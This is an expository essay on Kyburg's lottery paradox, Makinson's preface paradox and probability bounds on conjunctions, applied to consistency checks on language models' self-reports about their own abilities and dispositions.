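# Should a model's stated beliefs be closed under conjunction? Kyburg's argument and consistency checks on AI self-reports

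## Stated beliefs and the different things "consistent" can mean

Closure under conjunction is the principle that a rational person who believes A and believes B must also believe "A and B". In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg argued that this principle fails for beliefs that are well supported but not certain, and that a reasonable person can therefore hold a set of beliefs that cannot all be true. For decades this was a debate within epistemology. It now also matters in practice, because researchers test language models by asking them related questions and comparing the answers, and they must decide which combinations of answers to count as inconsistent.

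Suppose a developer asks a model sixty questions about itself, such as whether it can translate Finnish, whether it would drop a correct answer if a user objected, and whether it prefers some tasks to others. The model states 95% confidence in each answer, then adds that at least one of the sixty is probably wrong. The sixty-one statements can't all be true, because if all sixty answers are right, the last statement is wrong. Whether this is a fault in the model depends on what "consistent" means, and the word has at least four meanings that people often confuse.

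### Beliefs, reports and degrees of confidence

A *stated belief* is a proposition that a model affirms when asked, with or without a stated confidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute in computer science, philosophy and economics over whether it is legitimate to credit language models with beliefs. The term "stated belief" leaves that dispute open, because it refers only to what a model affirms, which anyone can observe.

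A *self-report* is a statement a model makes about its own abilities, dispositions, preferences, intentions or internal states. According to *Don't Ask* (2026), most research on what models know about themselves concerns factual self-knowledge, with separate lines of work on models predicting their own behaviour and on models reporting internal states. For example, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models, for each subject on a large multiple-choice exam, how often they would abandon a correct answer under pushback. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject.

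A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1, and the *doubt* in that proposition is 1 minus the credence. The model has a credence of 0.95 in each of the sixty answers, so its doubt in each is 0.05. Outright belief doesn't come in degrees. A person either believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria or doesn't.

An *acceptance threshold*, the credence above which a proposition counts as believed outright, usually links the two. The resulting view is called the Lockean thesis. Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* states it as the claim that believing a proposition outright is rational exactly when a credence above the threshold is rational, where the threshold is close to 1 but below it. Kyburg's *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013, dating from 1997) bases the threshold on the stakes. If the ratio of possible loss to possible gain in some class of decisions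 always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a probability of 0.75 can be treated as certainty, because nobody making those decisions will meet odds that make it worth betting against the proposition. With a threshold of 0.9, all sixty answers count as believed, and so does the closing remark, provided that the model's "probably" also means a credence above 0.9.

Credences have their own standard, *probabilistic coherence*, which requires them to obey the axioms of probability. One consequence is that the credence in a statement and the credence in its negation must add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that puts 0.7 on a claim being supported and 0.6 on its not being supported. Such a system could still look well calibrated, meaning that things it rates at 70% turn out true about 70% of the time. This is possible because a calibration score averages over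 many cases and doesn't compare two answers about the same case.

Li and his co-authors then tested the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation. When they measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply, it rejected both statements in 196 pairs. When they had the model write out its probabilities instead, both were on the same side of one half in only 57 pairs. The written probabilities are the ones that count as stated beliefs, and this evidence suggests they can be much more consistent about negation than the first-word probabilities.

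Rejecting both a proposition and its negation is a fault in credences but need not be one in outright belief. Someone who has no idea whether it will rain tomorrow can decline to believe that it will and decline to believe that it won't, but they cannot coherently give each a probability below one half. Incoherence does not prove that someone reported their credences insincerely. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows that a decision maker may truthfully hold beliefs that break the axioms.

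Conversely, a model's credences can be coherent even when its outright beliefs cannot all be true. The probability axioms allow a credence of 0.95 in each of sixty answers together with a high credence that at least one of them is false.

### Four demands

The weakest consistency requirement is *no contradictory pair*, which means that a model never affirms both A and not-A. *Are Language Models Rational* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of believing both that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in France. In self-reports, a model would violate the requirement by affirming both "I would keep a correct answer if a user objected" and "I would not".

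Perez and Long (2023) point out in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that a model's reports in two different contexts can contradict each other and yet each be true in its own context. A model instructed to defer to users may behave differently from the same model without that instruction, so both reports can be true, just as "it is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. In any case, the sixty answers contain no contradictory pair.

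A stricter requirement is *no jointly inconsistent set*, whatever the set's size. Dellsén, in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, imagines a tennis fan who believes of each of two favourite players that she will win the next Wimbledon, while knowing that only one player can. Any two of these three beliefs could be true together, but all three could not. The *smallest inconsistent subset*, the fewest statements in the set that cannot all be true, therefore has three members, compared with two for a contradictory pair. The model's sixty answers and closing remark break this rule too, but their smallest inconsistent subset is all sixty-one statements, assuming that none of the answers bears on another. If any one statement were removed, the rest could all be true.

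*Closure under conjunction*, which Kyburg called the conjunction principle, differs from the other two demands because it requires a further belief, whereas they rule out combinations of beliefs. Dellsén's tennis fan also illustrates this. She believes that each of her favourites will reach the final but refuses to believe that they will play each other there. Her beliefs don't conflict with one another, but she violates closure because she doesn't believe the conjunction. For the model, closure would mean affirming one very long statement that all sixty answers are right, but it says the opposite in its closing remark.

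The most demanding of the four is *closure under all logical consequences*, which requires one to believe everything that follows from one's beliefs, taken singly or together. A model that affirms "I can translate Finnish and Estonian" must also affirm "I can translate Estonian". If it affirms "I recheck my answer whenever a user objects" and "this user objected", it must also affirm that it will recheck its answer. Dellsén calls the combination of full closure and joint consistency *deductive cogency*.

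He applies it to what a person believes or *is prepared to believe*, since any belief has infinitely many consequences and nobody could think of them all. The qualification also suits language models. Sixty answers can be joined into more than a billion billion different conjunctions, and no developer will ask about each one, so the sensible question is what the model would affirm if asked.

Nearly all the controversial content of full closure lies in closure under conjunction. Anything that follows from several statements also follows from their conjunction, so closure under conjunction and closure under the consequences of single statements together give the consequences of any finite number of beliefs. A believer with coherent credences and a threshold for belief automatically satisfies the single-statement condition. Kyburg proves that if T entails W, then W is at least as probable as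 T, so W meets any threshold that T meets. Someone who gives up closure under conjunction can therefore still draw inferences from one premise at a time.

Consistency and closure are also independent of each other. The tennis fan who won't put her two finalists in the same match has consistent beliefs that aren't closed under conjunction, while a person who believed every sentence would have beliefs that are closed but inconsistent. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) asks whether beliefs may always be conjoined and whether they must be jointly consistent, and treats these questions as two complementary challenges to received opinion.

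### How closure produces a contradiction

Kyburg separates two senses in which beliefs can be inconsistent. *Strong inconsistency* is believing a single self-contradictory statement of the form "A and not A", such as "it is raining and it is not raining". *Weak inconsistency* is holding a set of beliefs that cannot all be true, although none of them contradicts itself. Kyburg thinks weak inconsistency is common and often unavoidable. One of his examples is a large database, which may contain no explicit contradiction and still have entries that cannot all be true. Another is a long series of scientific measurements. One can be sure that each measurement is accurate to within three standard deviations, and just as sure that at least one of a thousand or so is not.

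By these definitions, even a pair of contradictory beliefs is only weakly inconsistent as long as nobody joins them into a single belief. Closure under conjunction requires joining them, and it also requires joining the beliefs in larger sets.

The model's answers are A1 to A60, and its closing remark, N, is that not all of them are true. The model believes A1 and believes A2, so by closure it must believe "A1 and A2". It also believes A3, so it must believe "A1 and A2 and A3". After fifty-nine such steps, it must believe C, the conjunction of all sixty answers. But N is the negation of C, so after one more step the model must believe "C and not C".

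That is strong inconsistency, even though each starting belief and each of the sixty uses of the rule seemed unobjectionable. Full closure has a worse result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains, every proposition is a logical consequence of an inconsistent set, so the model would have to affirm every proposition, including that Paris is in Peru.

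Wheeler's *Two puzzles concerning measures of uncertainty and the positive Boolean connectives* lists three principles, at least one of which has to be given up: that it is rational to accept what is very likely true, that it is not rational to accept a proposition one knows to be inconsistent, and the conjunction principle. The sixty answers bring these principles into conflict, as do the two older puzzles they resemble, Kyburg's lottery and Makinson's preface. Douven reports that hardly anyone proposes believing contradictions, so the debate is mostly about the first and third principles.

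### Why compare answers at all

Evaluators often can't mark a model's answers right or wrong, which is one reason they care about consistency. A *consistency check* is a test that compares a model's answers to logically related questions with one another, so it needs no answer key.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed the idea for models that may outperform every human available to grade them. The evaluator picks questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation, whatever those answers are, and checks whether the model's answers violate it. For example, a forecaster that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. The method also works on chess positions that no human can evaluate correctly. Rotating a board doesn't change who is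 winning if there are no pawns and castling is no longer possible, yet they found such positions where a rotation sharply changed the estimate of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level. Such a failure proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one.

The practical gain is clearest in forecasting, where outcomes aren't known until later. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a set of 3,000 checks on questions that will not resolve until 2028, and an evaluator can score a model on them today. On other questions, whose outcomes were already known, they found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate overall, though some of the checks carried little information.

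Often there is no independent measurement to check a model's self-reports against. Blandfort and Pawar could compare what models reported about caving to pushback with how often they caved, because they had measured it. But they note that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may meet, and that long tasks with tools or several parties are hard to construct and to measure faithfully. A developer would most like to just ask the model about those situations. For reports about internal states, it is not even clear what to check them against. Perez and Long make a basic level of consistency one of their criteria for taking such reports seriously. They sensibly add that failing this test shows that a model's reports are unreliable evidence, but doesn't show that the model lacks the states in question.

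A check for joint consistency would correctly flag the model with the sixty answers, because its sixty-one statements can't all be true. But the developer would learn very little from the check, because the model had already said that one of its answers was probably wrong.

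## Kyburg's argument against the conjunction principle

Kyburg first presented his argument in 1959, at a meeting of the Association for Symbolic Logic, and published it in 1961 in his book *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief*. Makinson recalls that it appeared in the middle of the book, which had no index, and that little suggested it would become better known than most of the rest. In *Conjunctivitis* (1970), Kyburg jokingly used the title as a diagnosis for philosophers who insist on conjoining beliefs in every context. He restated the argument twice in 1997, in *Probabilistic Acceptance* and *The Rule of Adjunction and Reasonable Inference*. Adjunction is the basic logical rule for inferring "P and Q" from P and Q separately.

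Kyburg accepted that step in deductive logic and objected to it only for beliefs that fall short of certainty.

### The lottery

Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999, which is surely enough for belief if any probability short of certainty is. The first premise is that high probability suffices for acceptance, so it is reasonable to believe that ticket 1 will lose. Nothing distinguishes ticket 1 from the others, so it is just as reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose.

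The conjunction principle joins these beliefs into the single belief that no ticket will win, just as it joined the model's sixty answers. But everyone who knows the rules also believes that one ticket will win, so the result is again a contradiction. The remaining premise is that nobody can reasonably accept a statement they know to be contradictory. The three premises are therefore inconsistent, though each looks right.

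Kyburg's argument works for every threshold below 1, so raising the threshold above 0.999999 doesn't avoid it. For a threshold of 1 − ε, the lottery needs 1/ε tickets, rounded up to a whole number. Each ticket then wins with probability at most ε, so "this ticket will lose" has a probability of at least 1 − ε and meets the threshold. A threshold of 0.99 fails with 100 tickets, and a threshold of 0.9999 fails with 10,000. If a statement must exceed the threshold rather than just reach it, one extra ticket is enough.

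The argument also works without gambling or a guaranteed winner, as in Wheeler's version about air travel. He books a flight from Philadelphia to Denver and believes he will arrive safely, because he puts his risk of dying on a plane in the United States in any given year at about 1 in 350,000, and the risk on a single scheduled flight even lower. The same reasoning applies to every other scheduled flight, yet he also believes that somebody will die in an accident on an American carrier in the coming year. No law of nature requires such a death, and in 2002 there were 34 accidents but no fatalities, for the first time in twenty years. Wheeler was surprised to learn this, which he takes as a sign that he really had believed somebody would die.

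Cases like the lottery also arise in ordinary statistics, although one of Kyburg's own examples needs correcting. In *Rational Belief* (1983), he considers an unknown average estimated from a sample. Infinitely many intervals each have, say, a 95% probability of containing it. He mistakenly claims that the part common to all these intervals is very small, so that one can be equally confident that the average lies outside it. Any interval with 95% of the probability must include the middle 90%, so the common part is large. The example works if one instead divides the range of possible values into a hundred slices, each with a 1% probability of containing the average. The average has a 99% probability of lying outside any given slice, but it must lie in one of them.

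### Why Kyburg gave up conjunction

Someone who keeps the conjunction principle has to withhold belief from some or all of the statements about individual tickets, however probable they are.

A person could, for example, believe that each of tickets 1 to 999,999 will lose but not believe this of the last ticket. The evidence about every ticket is the same, so Kyburg calls this choice "grotesquely arbitrary".

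Withholding belief that any given ticket will lose treats the tickets alike, but Kyburg thinks it gives up too much. His main example is the statistical test. A statistician rejects a hypothesis because the observed result would have been very improbable if the hypothesis were true. On Kyburg's reading, the statistician refuses to believe that the sample was a rare one, like a winning ticket. If improbability is never reason enough to believe that a ticket will lose, it isn't reason enough to reject the hypothesis either.

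Kyburg gives a parallel example with a coin. Suppose the evidence puts the coin's chance of heads between 0.49 and 0.51. The probability of seven heads in the next seven tosses is then below 0.01, so at a threshold of 0.99 one may accept that the tosses won't all come up heads. But the same calculation applies to each of the other 127 possible sequences, such as heads-tails-tails-heads-tails-heads-heads, so one may accept of each sequence that it won't occur, even though one of them will.

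The comparison with statistical testing is looser than Kyburg suggests. Statisticians choose in advance which results will count against a hypothesis, usually because a rival hypothesis would make those results more likely, and nothing comparable singles out one lottery ticket. A defender of the conjunction principle could therefore accept the test but reject the lottery beliefs. Still, the example shows that anyone who rules out low probability alone as a ground for disbelief has to explain why it is acceptable in statistical testing.

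The most drastic way to withhold belief is to accept nothing that isn't certain. Kyburg responded to this proposal as early as 1963. According to Makinson, he answered that it would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. A measured distance always has some chance of being wrong, and so does a report that someone else gathered the data properly. Direct observation can also be wrong. In one of Kyburg's examples, a person thinks they see a cat on the porch, looks more closely and finds that it is a mongoose. The first belief was reasonable even though it was false, and a rule that demands certainty would have excluded it along with all the similar beliefs that are true.

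Subtler proposals limit what one may believe by requiring some further condition besides high probability. Douven and Williamson argue in *Generalizing the lottery paradox* that a broad class of these proposals ends up requiring a probability of 1.

Kyburg also had a positive reason for blaming conjunction, based on his account of what justifies accepting a belief. He divides what a person accepts into two levels. The *evidential corpus* holds statements that nobody is currently questioning, such as the design of the coin or the known error of a measuring instrument. The *practical corpus* holds whatever is probable enough relative to that evidence. In the coin example, the evidence might have to meet a standard of 0.999, while the practical conclusions need only 0.99.

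Because of this division, a person who accepts that ticket 1 will lose can't then treat it as settled, give it a probability of 1, and freely conjoin it with other settled matters. In Kyburg's scheme, they must test every candidate for acceptance against the evidence, which still includes only the facts about the lottery. Accepting that ticket 1 will lose adds nothing to the case for "tickets 1 and 2 will both lose". As Kyburg explains in *Evidential and Practical Certainty* (1989), statements enter the practical corpus by being probable, so there is no reason to expect that the conjunction of two of them will be probable enough to enter as well. Sometimes it will be, and then one may accept it. If someone questions a piece of the evidence itself, they must test it in the same way against a still stricter body of evidence, so conjunction isn't guaranteed at the higher level either.

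Kyburg's argument applies even to a perfect reasoner. He treats acceptance as a commitment, and he allows that anyone who accepts the axioms of set theory is committed to all of their consequences, including theorems that nobody will ever prove. But he still rejects closure for empirical beliefs. A reasoner with unlimited time and memory would still find that each ticket in the lottery is very likely to lose and that it is certainly false that they will all lose. The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed, holding that people are committed to the consequences of everything they accept, taken together.

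### How the stakes set the threshold

If belief needs a threshold, there must be some way to set it, but the philosopher Fred Dretske complained that any choice seemed arbitrary. Kyburg starts his answer with the purpose of acceptance. Richard Braithwaite had earlier proposed that to accept a proposition is to be prepared to act as if it were true. But for almost any proposition, one can invent bizarre circumstances in which nobody would act on it. Kyburg therefore ties acceptance to a range of circumstances, such as planning a trip by public transport. To accept a proposition within that range is to stop treating it as a suitable matter for a bet.

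In his example, the odds lie between 1:3 and 3:1, so the threshold is 0.75. Someone who bets against a proposition with that probability wins one time in four, so the bet is worth making only if the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss. In general, if the odds never exceed r to 1, the threshold is r/(r + 1).

Kyburg suggests that in ordinary life people don't usually consider gambles at more than 20:1, which gives a threshold for belief of about 0.95. When they buy insurance, the odds may be 100:1 or 1000:1, which gives thresholds of about 0.99 and 0.999. He also teases conservative academic epistemologists, who he says seem to feel that they should avoid risky decisions altogether. The odds they contemplate are then close to 1:1, so they may believe anything slightly more probable than not.

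Being offered a bet can also change the context. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird puts a top on the cage and doesn't think of betting on whether Tweety can fly. If a shifty-eyed stranger then offers two to one that Tweety can't, the offer is evidence that Tweety may not be able to fly. Most people accept that a coin will land heads about half the time, but someone offered a huge payoff would start to wonder whether the coin was biased and could no longer take its fairness for granted.

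The paradox still arises when a person is deciding whether to buy a ticket, even though a ticket is a bet at very long odds, because commercial lotteries pay out less than they take in. Suppose that each of the million tickets costs $1 and the single prize is $500,000. A buyer risks $1 to gain $499,999, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.999998. The probability that the ticket will lose is higher, at 0.999999. Kyburg's test therefore permits the buyer to believe that this ticket will lose, and to believe the same of every other ticket.

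Dretske's complaint still has some force. Kyburg's formula is only as definite as the range of odds that goes into it, and people don't have a definite set of bets in mind that they might face. Kyburg conceded that philosophers had given the question little thought. Still, his account explains why someone can reasonably believe that their house won't burn down when planning a holiday, but decline to rely on that belief when the insurance is due.

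### Inconsistencies that nobody can root out

Without the conjunction principle, the lottery beliefs never lead to belief in a contradiction, because a statement of the form "A and not A" has a probability of zero and can't pass any threshold. The beliefs are still weakly inconsistent, meaning that all million and one of them cannot be true together. Many philosophers would consider even this a serious problem. The usual advice to someone who discovers an inconsistency is to find the belief at fault and drop it. Kyburg replies that in some of the most respectable parts of science, no particular belief is at fault.

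Kyburg's example is an instrument that measures distance, with errors spread around zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. If it gives a reading of 23.40 and the accepted margin is three standard deviations, one may be practically certain that the true distance is between 23.25 and 23.55. When errors follow a bell curve, such a statement is right about 99.7% of the time. After a thousand measurements, an experimenter has a thousand such statements and good reason to think that two or three of them are false.

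Kyburg slightly overstates his case when he claims that one can be *equally* sure of a bad measurement among a thousand or so. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one bad measurement in a thousand is about 93%, and it takes some 2,200 measurements to reach 99.7%. The example still works, since laboratories make far more measurements than that.

The experimenter can't repair the inconsistency by dropping a measurement, because nothing in the data shows which one to drop. Discarding them all would lose hundreds of good results to remove two or three bad ones. Withdrawing the statement that some are bad would mean ignoring what the experimenter knows about the instrument. Later work may identify an outlier, and Kyburg agrees that the experimenter should then reject it. Until then, keeping the whole set is better than any alternative.

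The same difficulty can arise with far fewer statements and no statistics. In another of Kyburg's examples, someone comparing boards for a bookcase finds that the first is the same length as the second, the second the same length as the third, and so on down the row, but that the first is definitely longer than the last. Each comparison was as careful as the others, so there are no grounds for picking out the faulty one. Kyburg argues that rejecting them all, on the principle that nobody can directly judge two lengths to be equal, would mean giving up on measurement. Replacing "equal" with "approximately equal" doesn't help the theory either, because approximate equality isn't transitive.

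The lottery beliefs conflict because small doubts add up across many statements, while the beliefs about the boards conflict because some differences in length are too small to see. In both examples, every statement has equally good support, and the conflict lies in the set as a whole.

### The preface

Makinson reached a similar problem without using probability. In 1964 he was a graduate student who had not heard of Kyburg's work. While reading R. L. Wilder's textbook on the foundations of mathematics, he noticed that Wilder thanked his colleagues and then took responsibility for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". Such admissions are usually a social ritual, but Makinson (1965) observed in *The Paradox of the Preface* that they can also be sincere statements of belief.

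Suppose that a writer makes many assertions in a book, s1 to sn, and believes each of them. Readers found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, in passages that had seemed just as sound. The writer sensibly concludes that the new book contains mistakes too, and says so in the preface. This statement amounts to the negation of "s1 and s2 and ... and sn". The writer now believes every assertion in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false, and is aware of the inconsistency, which most people with inconsistent beliefs are not.

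The preface case involves no threshold or numerical probabilities. It also doesn't depend on hedging words. Philosophers had already puzzled over remarks like "I believe that there is a train at 10.15, but I could be wrong", where the difficulty might lie in the meaning of "could". In the preface, the writer says outright that there are errors. Makinson adds that the puzzle isn't confined to authors. Everyone would think a philosopher rash for announcing that all of their present views were correct, and one who expects some of them to turn out wrong is "simply being sensible and honest".

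The model from the previous section, with its sixty answers and closing remark, is more like this writer than the ticket-holder. The rules of a lottery guarantee that one of the ticket-holder's beliefs is false, and the evidence for each belief is identical. The writer has separate grounds for each assertion and expects a mistake only because of past experience, so the book might still turn out to have no errors.

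Kyburg and Makinson drew different conclusions. Kyburg used the lottery to argue against a rule for forming new beliefs, the conjunction principle, which allows a person to conjoin any two beliefs they already have. Makinson argued against the doctrine that it is never rational to hold logically incompatible beliefs. Accepting either conclusion requires accepting the other. Giving up the conjunction principle doesn't make the lottery beliefs consistent, so Kyburg also has to tolerate an inconsistent set. Someone who tolerates the writer's beliefs but keeps the conjunction principle must also allow the writer to believe a contradiction.

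Each case also helps answer an objection to the other. The lottery produces the same inconsistency as the preface with exact numbers, which makes it hard to blame the preface on the vagueness of everyday belief. And because the preface has no probabilities in it, the failure of conjunction in the lottery is hard to attribute only to some peculiarity of the probability calculus.

Makinson's original note draws a more cautious conclusion than it is known for. He distinguishes the claim that each of a person's beliefs is rational from the claim that the set of them is rational. He argues that the example proves only the first claim and seems paradoxical only when the two are confused. He admits the unwelcome result that the writer's beliefs are each rational but the set is not, so the writer must change them to have a rational set. His 2012 paper on the two paradoxes keeps the distinction but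 gives it a milder reading, almost exactly Kyburg's position, on which it can be irrational to accept a conjunction even when one accepts each part of it.

The milder reading is better. On the stricter conclusion, the writer must change something, but the note doesn't specify what. The writer could delete the admission from the preface and claim that the book has no mistakes, against all experience. Or they could withdraw assertions from the text until they no longer expected any mistakes, which in a long book would mean withdrawing many true assertions.

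## How much certainty a conjunction loses

The more statements a conjunction joins, the further its probability can fall below theirs. With two well-supported statements the drop is slight, but with sixty the conjunction can have no support at all. Kyburg shows why with two short theorems that use only the axioms of probability.

### A floor and a ceiling

The first theorem is that whatever follows from a statement is at least as probable as that statement, which permits inferences from one premise at a time. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.95 to "I can translate Finnish and Estonian". "I can translate Estonian" is true in every case that makes up the 0.95, and also in any case where the model can translate Estonian but not Finnish, so its probability is at least 0.95.

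The second theorem covers conjunctions. If someone's doubt in each of k statements is at most ε, the conjunction of all k has a probability of at least 1 − kε. The proof takes three steps:

1. The conjunction is false exactly when at least one of the k statements is false.
2. Adding up the k doubts counts every case with one false statement once, every case with two false statements twice, and so on. The total is therefore at least as large as the probability that some statement is false.
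3. Each doubt is at most ε, so the total is at most kε, which leaves at least 1 − kε for the conjunction.

The proof doesn't assume that the statements are independent, so the result holds no matter how their errors are related.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the theorem with a matchbox one unit long that holds two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 units long, lying lengthwise. End to end the matches would measure 1.7, so inside the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the matches represent two statements with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the overlap represents the cases where both are true. The statements fall short of certainty by 0.1 and 0.2, so their conjunction can fall short by at most 0.3.

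A conjunction is also never more probable than its least probable part, just as the overlap between the matches in the matchbox can't be longer than the shorter match. This limit follows from the first theorem, since a conjunction entails each of its parts.

Together, the two theorems imply that the doubt in any conclusion that follows from several premises can't exceed the sum of the doubts in those premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with proving this result in 1966 and treats it as the starting point of the probability logic that Ernest Adams developed.

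The limit on lost certainty applies only when the conclusion follows from the premises, as two of Edgington's examples show. Someone who is 90% confident that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% confident that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must be at least 70% confident that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But someone who is equally confident that Mary will beat John at tennis and that John will beat Sue can have any level of confidence that Mary will beat Sue, because the first two results don't guarantee the third.

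### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the ceiling the "conjunction rule", which is easy to confuse with Kyburg's conjunction principle. The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts, which violates the ceiling.

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, people read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Most people who ranked statements about her by probability put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people judging probability by resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller, but every feminist bank teller is a bank teller,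 so the first statement can't be more probable than the second.

Estimates of word counts showed the same pattern. One group of people estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" appear in four pages of a novel, and their median answer was 13.4. Another group estimated how many seven-letter words have "n" as the sixth letter, and their median was 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Each person answered only one of the questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The rankings of statements about Linda are stronger evidence, because the same people judged both the conjunction and its part.

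Researchers have since looked for the conjunction fallacy in language models. Kyburg's lottery argument doesn't justify it. He lets a person believe A and believe B without believing "A and B", but the first theorem rules out believing "A and B" without believing A. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the ceiling holds in Kyburg's theory of rational belief as well as in standard probability. A model that gives 0.9 to "I can translate Finnish and Estonian" and 0.8 to "I can translate Estonian" is therefore mistaken under both theories.

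### How many statements a contradiction needs

If statements can't all be true, their conjunction has a probability of 0. By the second theorem, this is possible only if kε is at least 1, so there must be at least 1/ε statements. A contradiction requires at least 20 statements if the doubt in each is at most 0.05, and at least 100 if it is at most 0.01. Kyburg's lottery with 1/ε tickets is therefore the smallest fair lottery that produces a contradiction at a threshold of 1 − ε.

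The same reasoning gives a test for credences. If k statements can't all be true, at least one is false in every possible case, so the doubts in them must add up to at least 1. If someone's credence in each statement is above a threshold t, each doubt is less than 1 − t, and the doubts add up to less than k(1 − t). When t is at least 1 − 1/k, that total is below 1, so the credences are incoherent. The lowest such t is 1/2 for two statements, 2/3 for three and 0.95 for twenty.

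Dellsén's tennis fan, who has two favourites for one Wimbledon title, holds three beliefs that can't all be true. If believing something requires a credence above 2/3, her credences break the probability axioms. She therefore can't defend her beliefs by comparing them to the lottery ticket-holder's, because the ticket-holder's credences are coherent.

This test catches only credences that are too high. Someone who gives 0.4 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation is also incoherent, but their doubts add up to 1.2, so they pass the test. The test also limits how high a person's threshold for belief can be. If a person with coherent credences believes k statements that they know can't all be true, their threshold must be below 1 − 1/k. *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* (Hawthorne and Bovens, 1999) similarly uses versions of the two paradoxes to work out a precise relationship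 between belief and degrees of confidence.

### The sixty answers

The model that gave sixty answers about itself had a credence of 0.95 in each. The table shows the possible probabilities for a conjunction of such answers, assuming the answers are logically independent.

| Answers, each at 0.95 | Lowest possible probability that all are right | Probability if errors are independent | Highest possible probability |
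|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.9025 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.95 |

For sixty answers the formula 1 − kε gives −2, which means that nothing is guaranteed. If errors are independent, so that learning that one answer is wrong gives no reason to doubt the others, the probability that all sixty are right is 0.95^60, or about 0.046. The closing remark, that at least one of the sixty is wrong, then has a probability of about 0.954, so the model can be slightly more confident in that remark than in any one of its answers. According to Makinson, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had noticed this possibility by 1929, when he wrote that we can be "nearly certain that one is false and nearly certain of each".

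The answers may not be independent, though. Adams and Levine state in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that the lowest values in the table can occur. If a conclusion needs every one of its premises, some coherent set of credences makes its doubt equal to the sum of the premises' doubts, or makes its probability 0 if that sum exceeds 1. The conjunction of the sixty answers would have probability 0 if exactly three of them had to be wrong, just as exactly three tickets must win in a lottery with three prizes. At the other extreme, if all sixty were right or wrong together, the conjunction would be as probable as any single answer.

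The closing remark can therefore have any probability from 0.05 to 1. A model that gave 95% to each answer and then added "and they are probably all right" could be just as coherent as one that expected a mistake. Which remark is better supported depends on how the model's errors about itself are related. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the model is completely wrong about itself and gets every answer wrong. Suppose also that its errors are otherwise independent, and that each answer's overall probability of being right is still 0.95. The probability that all sixty are right is then about 0.51, compared with 0.046 if all the errors are independent.

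The probability that at least one answer is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each answer is wrong. If the model claimed 99% confidence in each of its sixty answers, that sum would be 0.6, so it would be incoherent for the model to give "at least one is wrong" a probability of 95%, however its errors were related. Similarly, an author can reasonably admit to mistakes in the preface only if the author's doubts about the individual assertions are large enough to add up to that admission.

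### What many uncertain statements can still support

A long list of uncertain statements can give good support to a conclusion weaker than their conjunction. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say that they are Democrats. Together, the reports entail that exactly 629 are Democrats, but it would be rash to believe this, since a single false report could make it wrong. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are Democrats.

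Suppose each report has a 0.01 probability of being false. Among the 629 people who said they were Democrats, the expected number of false reports is then 6.29. The conclusion can fail only if at least 30 of these reports are false. If that has probability p, it contributes at least 30p to the expected number, so p is at most 6.29/30, or about 0.21. The conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 0.79, however the errors are correlated. For "exactly 629", the error probabilities of all thousand reports add up to 10, so no probability above zero is guaranteed.

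Adams and Levine solve such problems in general with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value a quantity can take within given limits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the resulting bound weights each premise according to how many premises must be removed along with it before the conclusion no longer follows, and a premise the conclusion doesn't need has a weight of zero. "At least 600" still follows until 30 of the 629 reports are removed, so each report contributes only a thirtieth of its doubt to the bound.

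The developer with the sixty answers can use the same method. The expected number of wrong answers is three, whether or not the errors are independent. "At least fifty are right" is false only if eleven or more are wrong, so its probability is at least 1 − 3/11, or about 0.73. If the errors are independent, the probability is above 0.999.

The claim that at least fifty-four of the sixty answers are right has a probability of at least 0.57 however the errors are related, and 0.97 if they are independent. Anyone who accepts this claim at a threshold of 0.95 is relying on an assumption about how the errors are related, as well as on the answers. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive" if its conclusion follows from its premises but is justified only because of an assumption of independence.

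### Conjunction as a lossy rule

The second theorem also suggests a compromise between always joining beliefs and never joining them. Makinson proposes keeping conjunction as a *lossy* rule, like compressing a digital image. Compression loses some detail, which is acceptable if the original is sharp and it isn't compressed too often. Similarly, adding a statement to a conjunction lowers the conjunction's probability by at most the probability that the statement is false.

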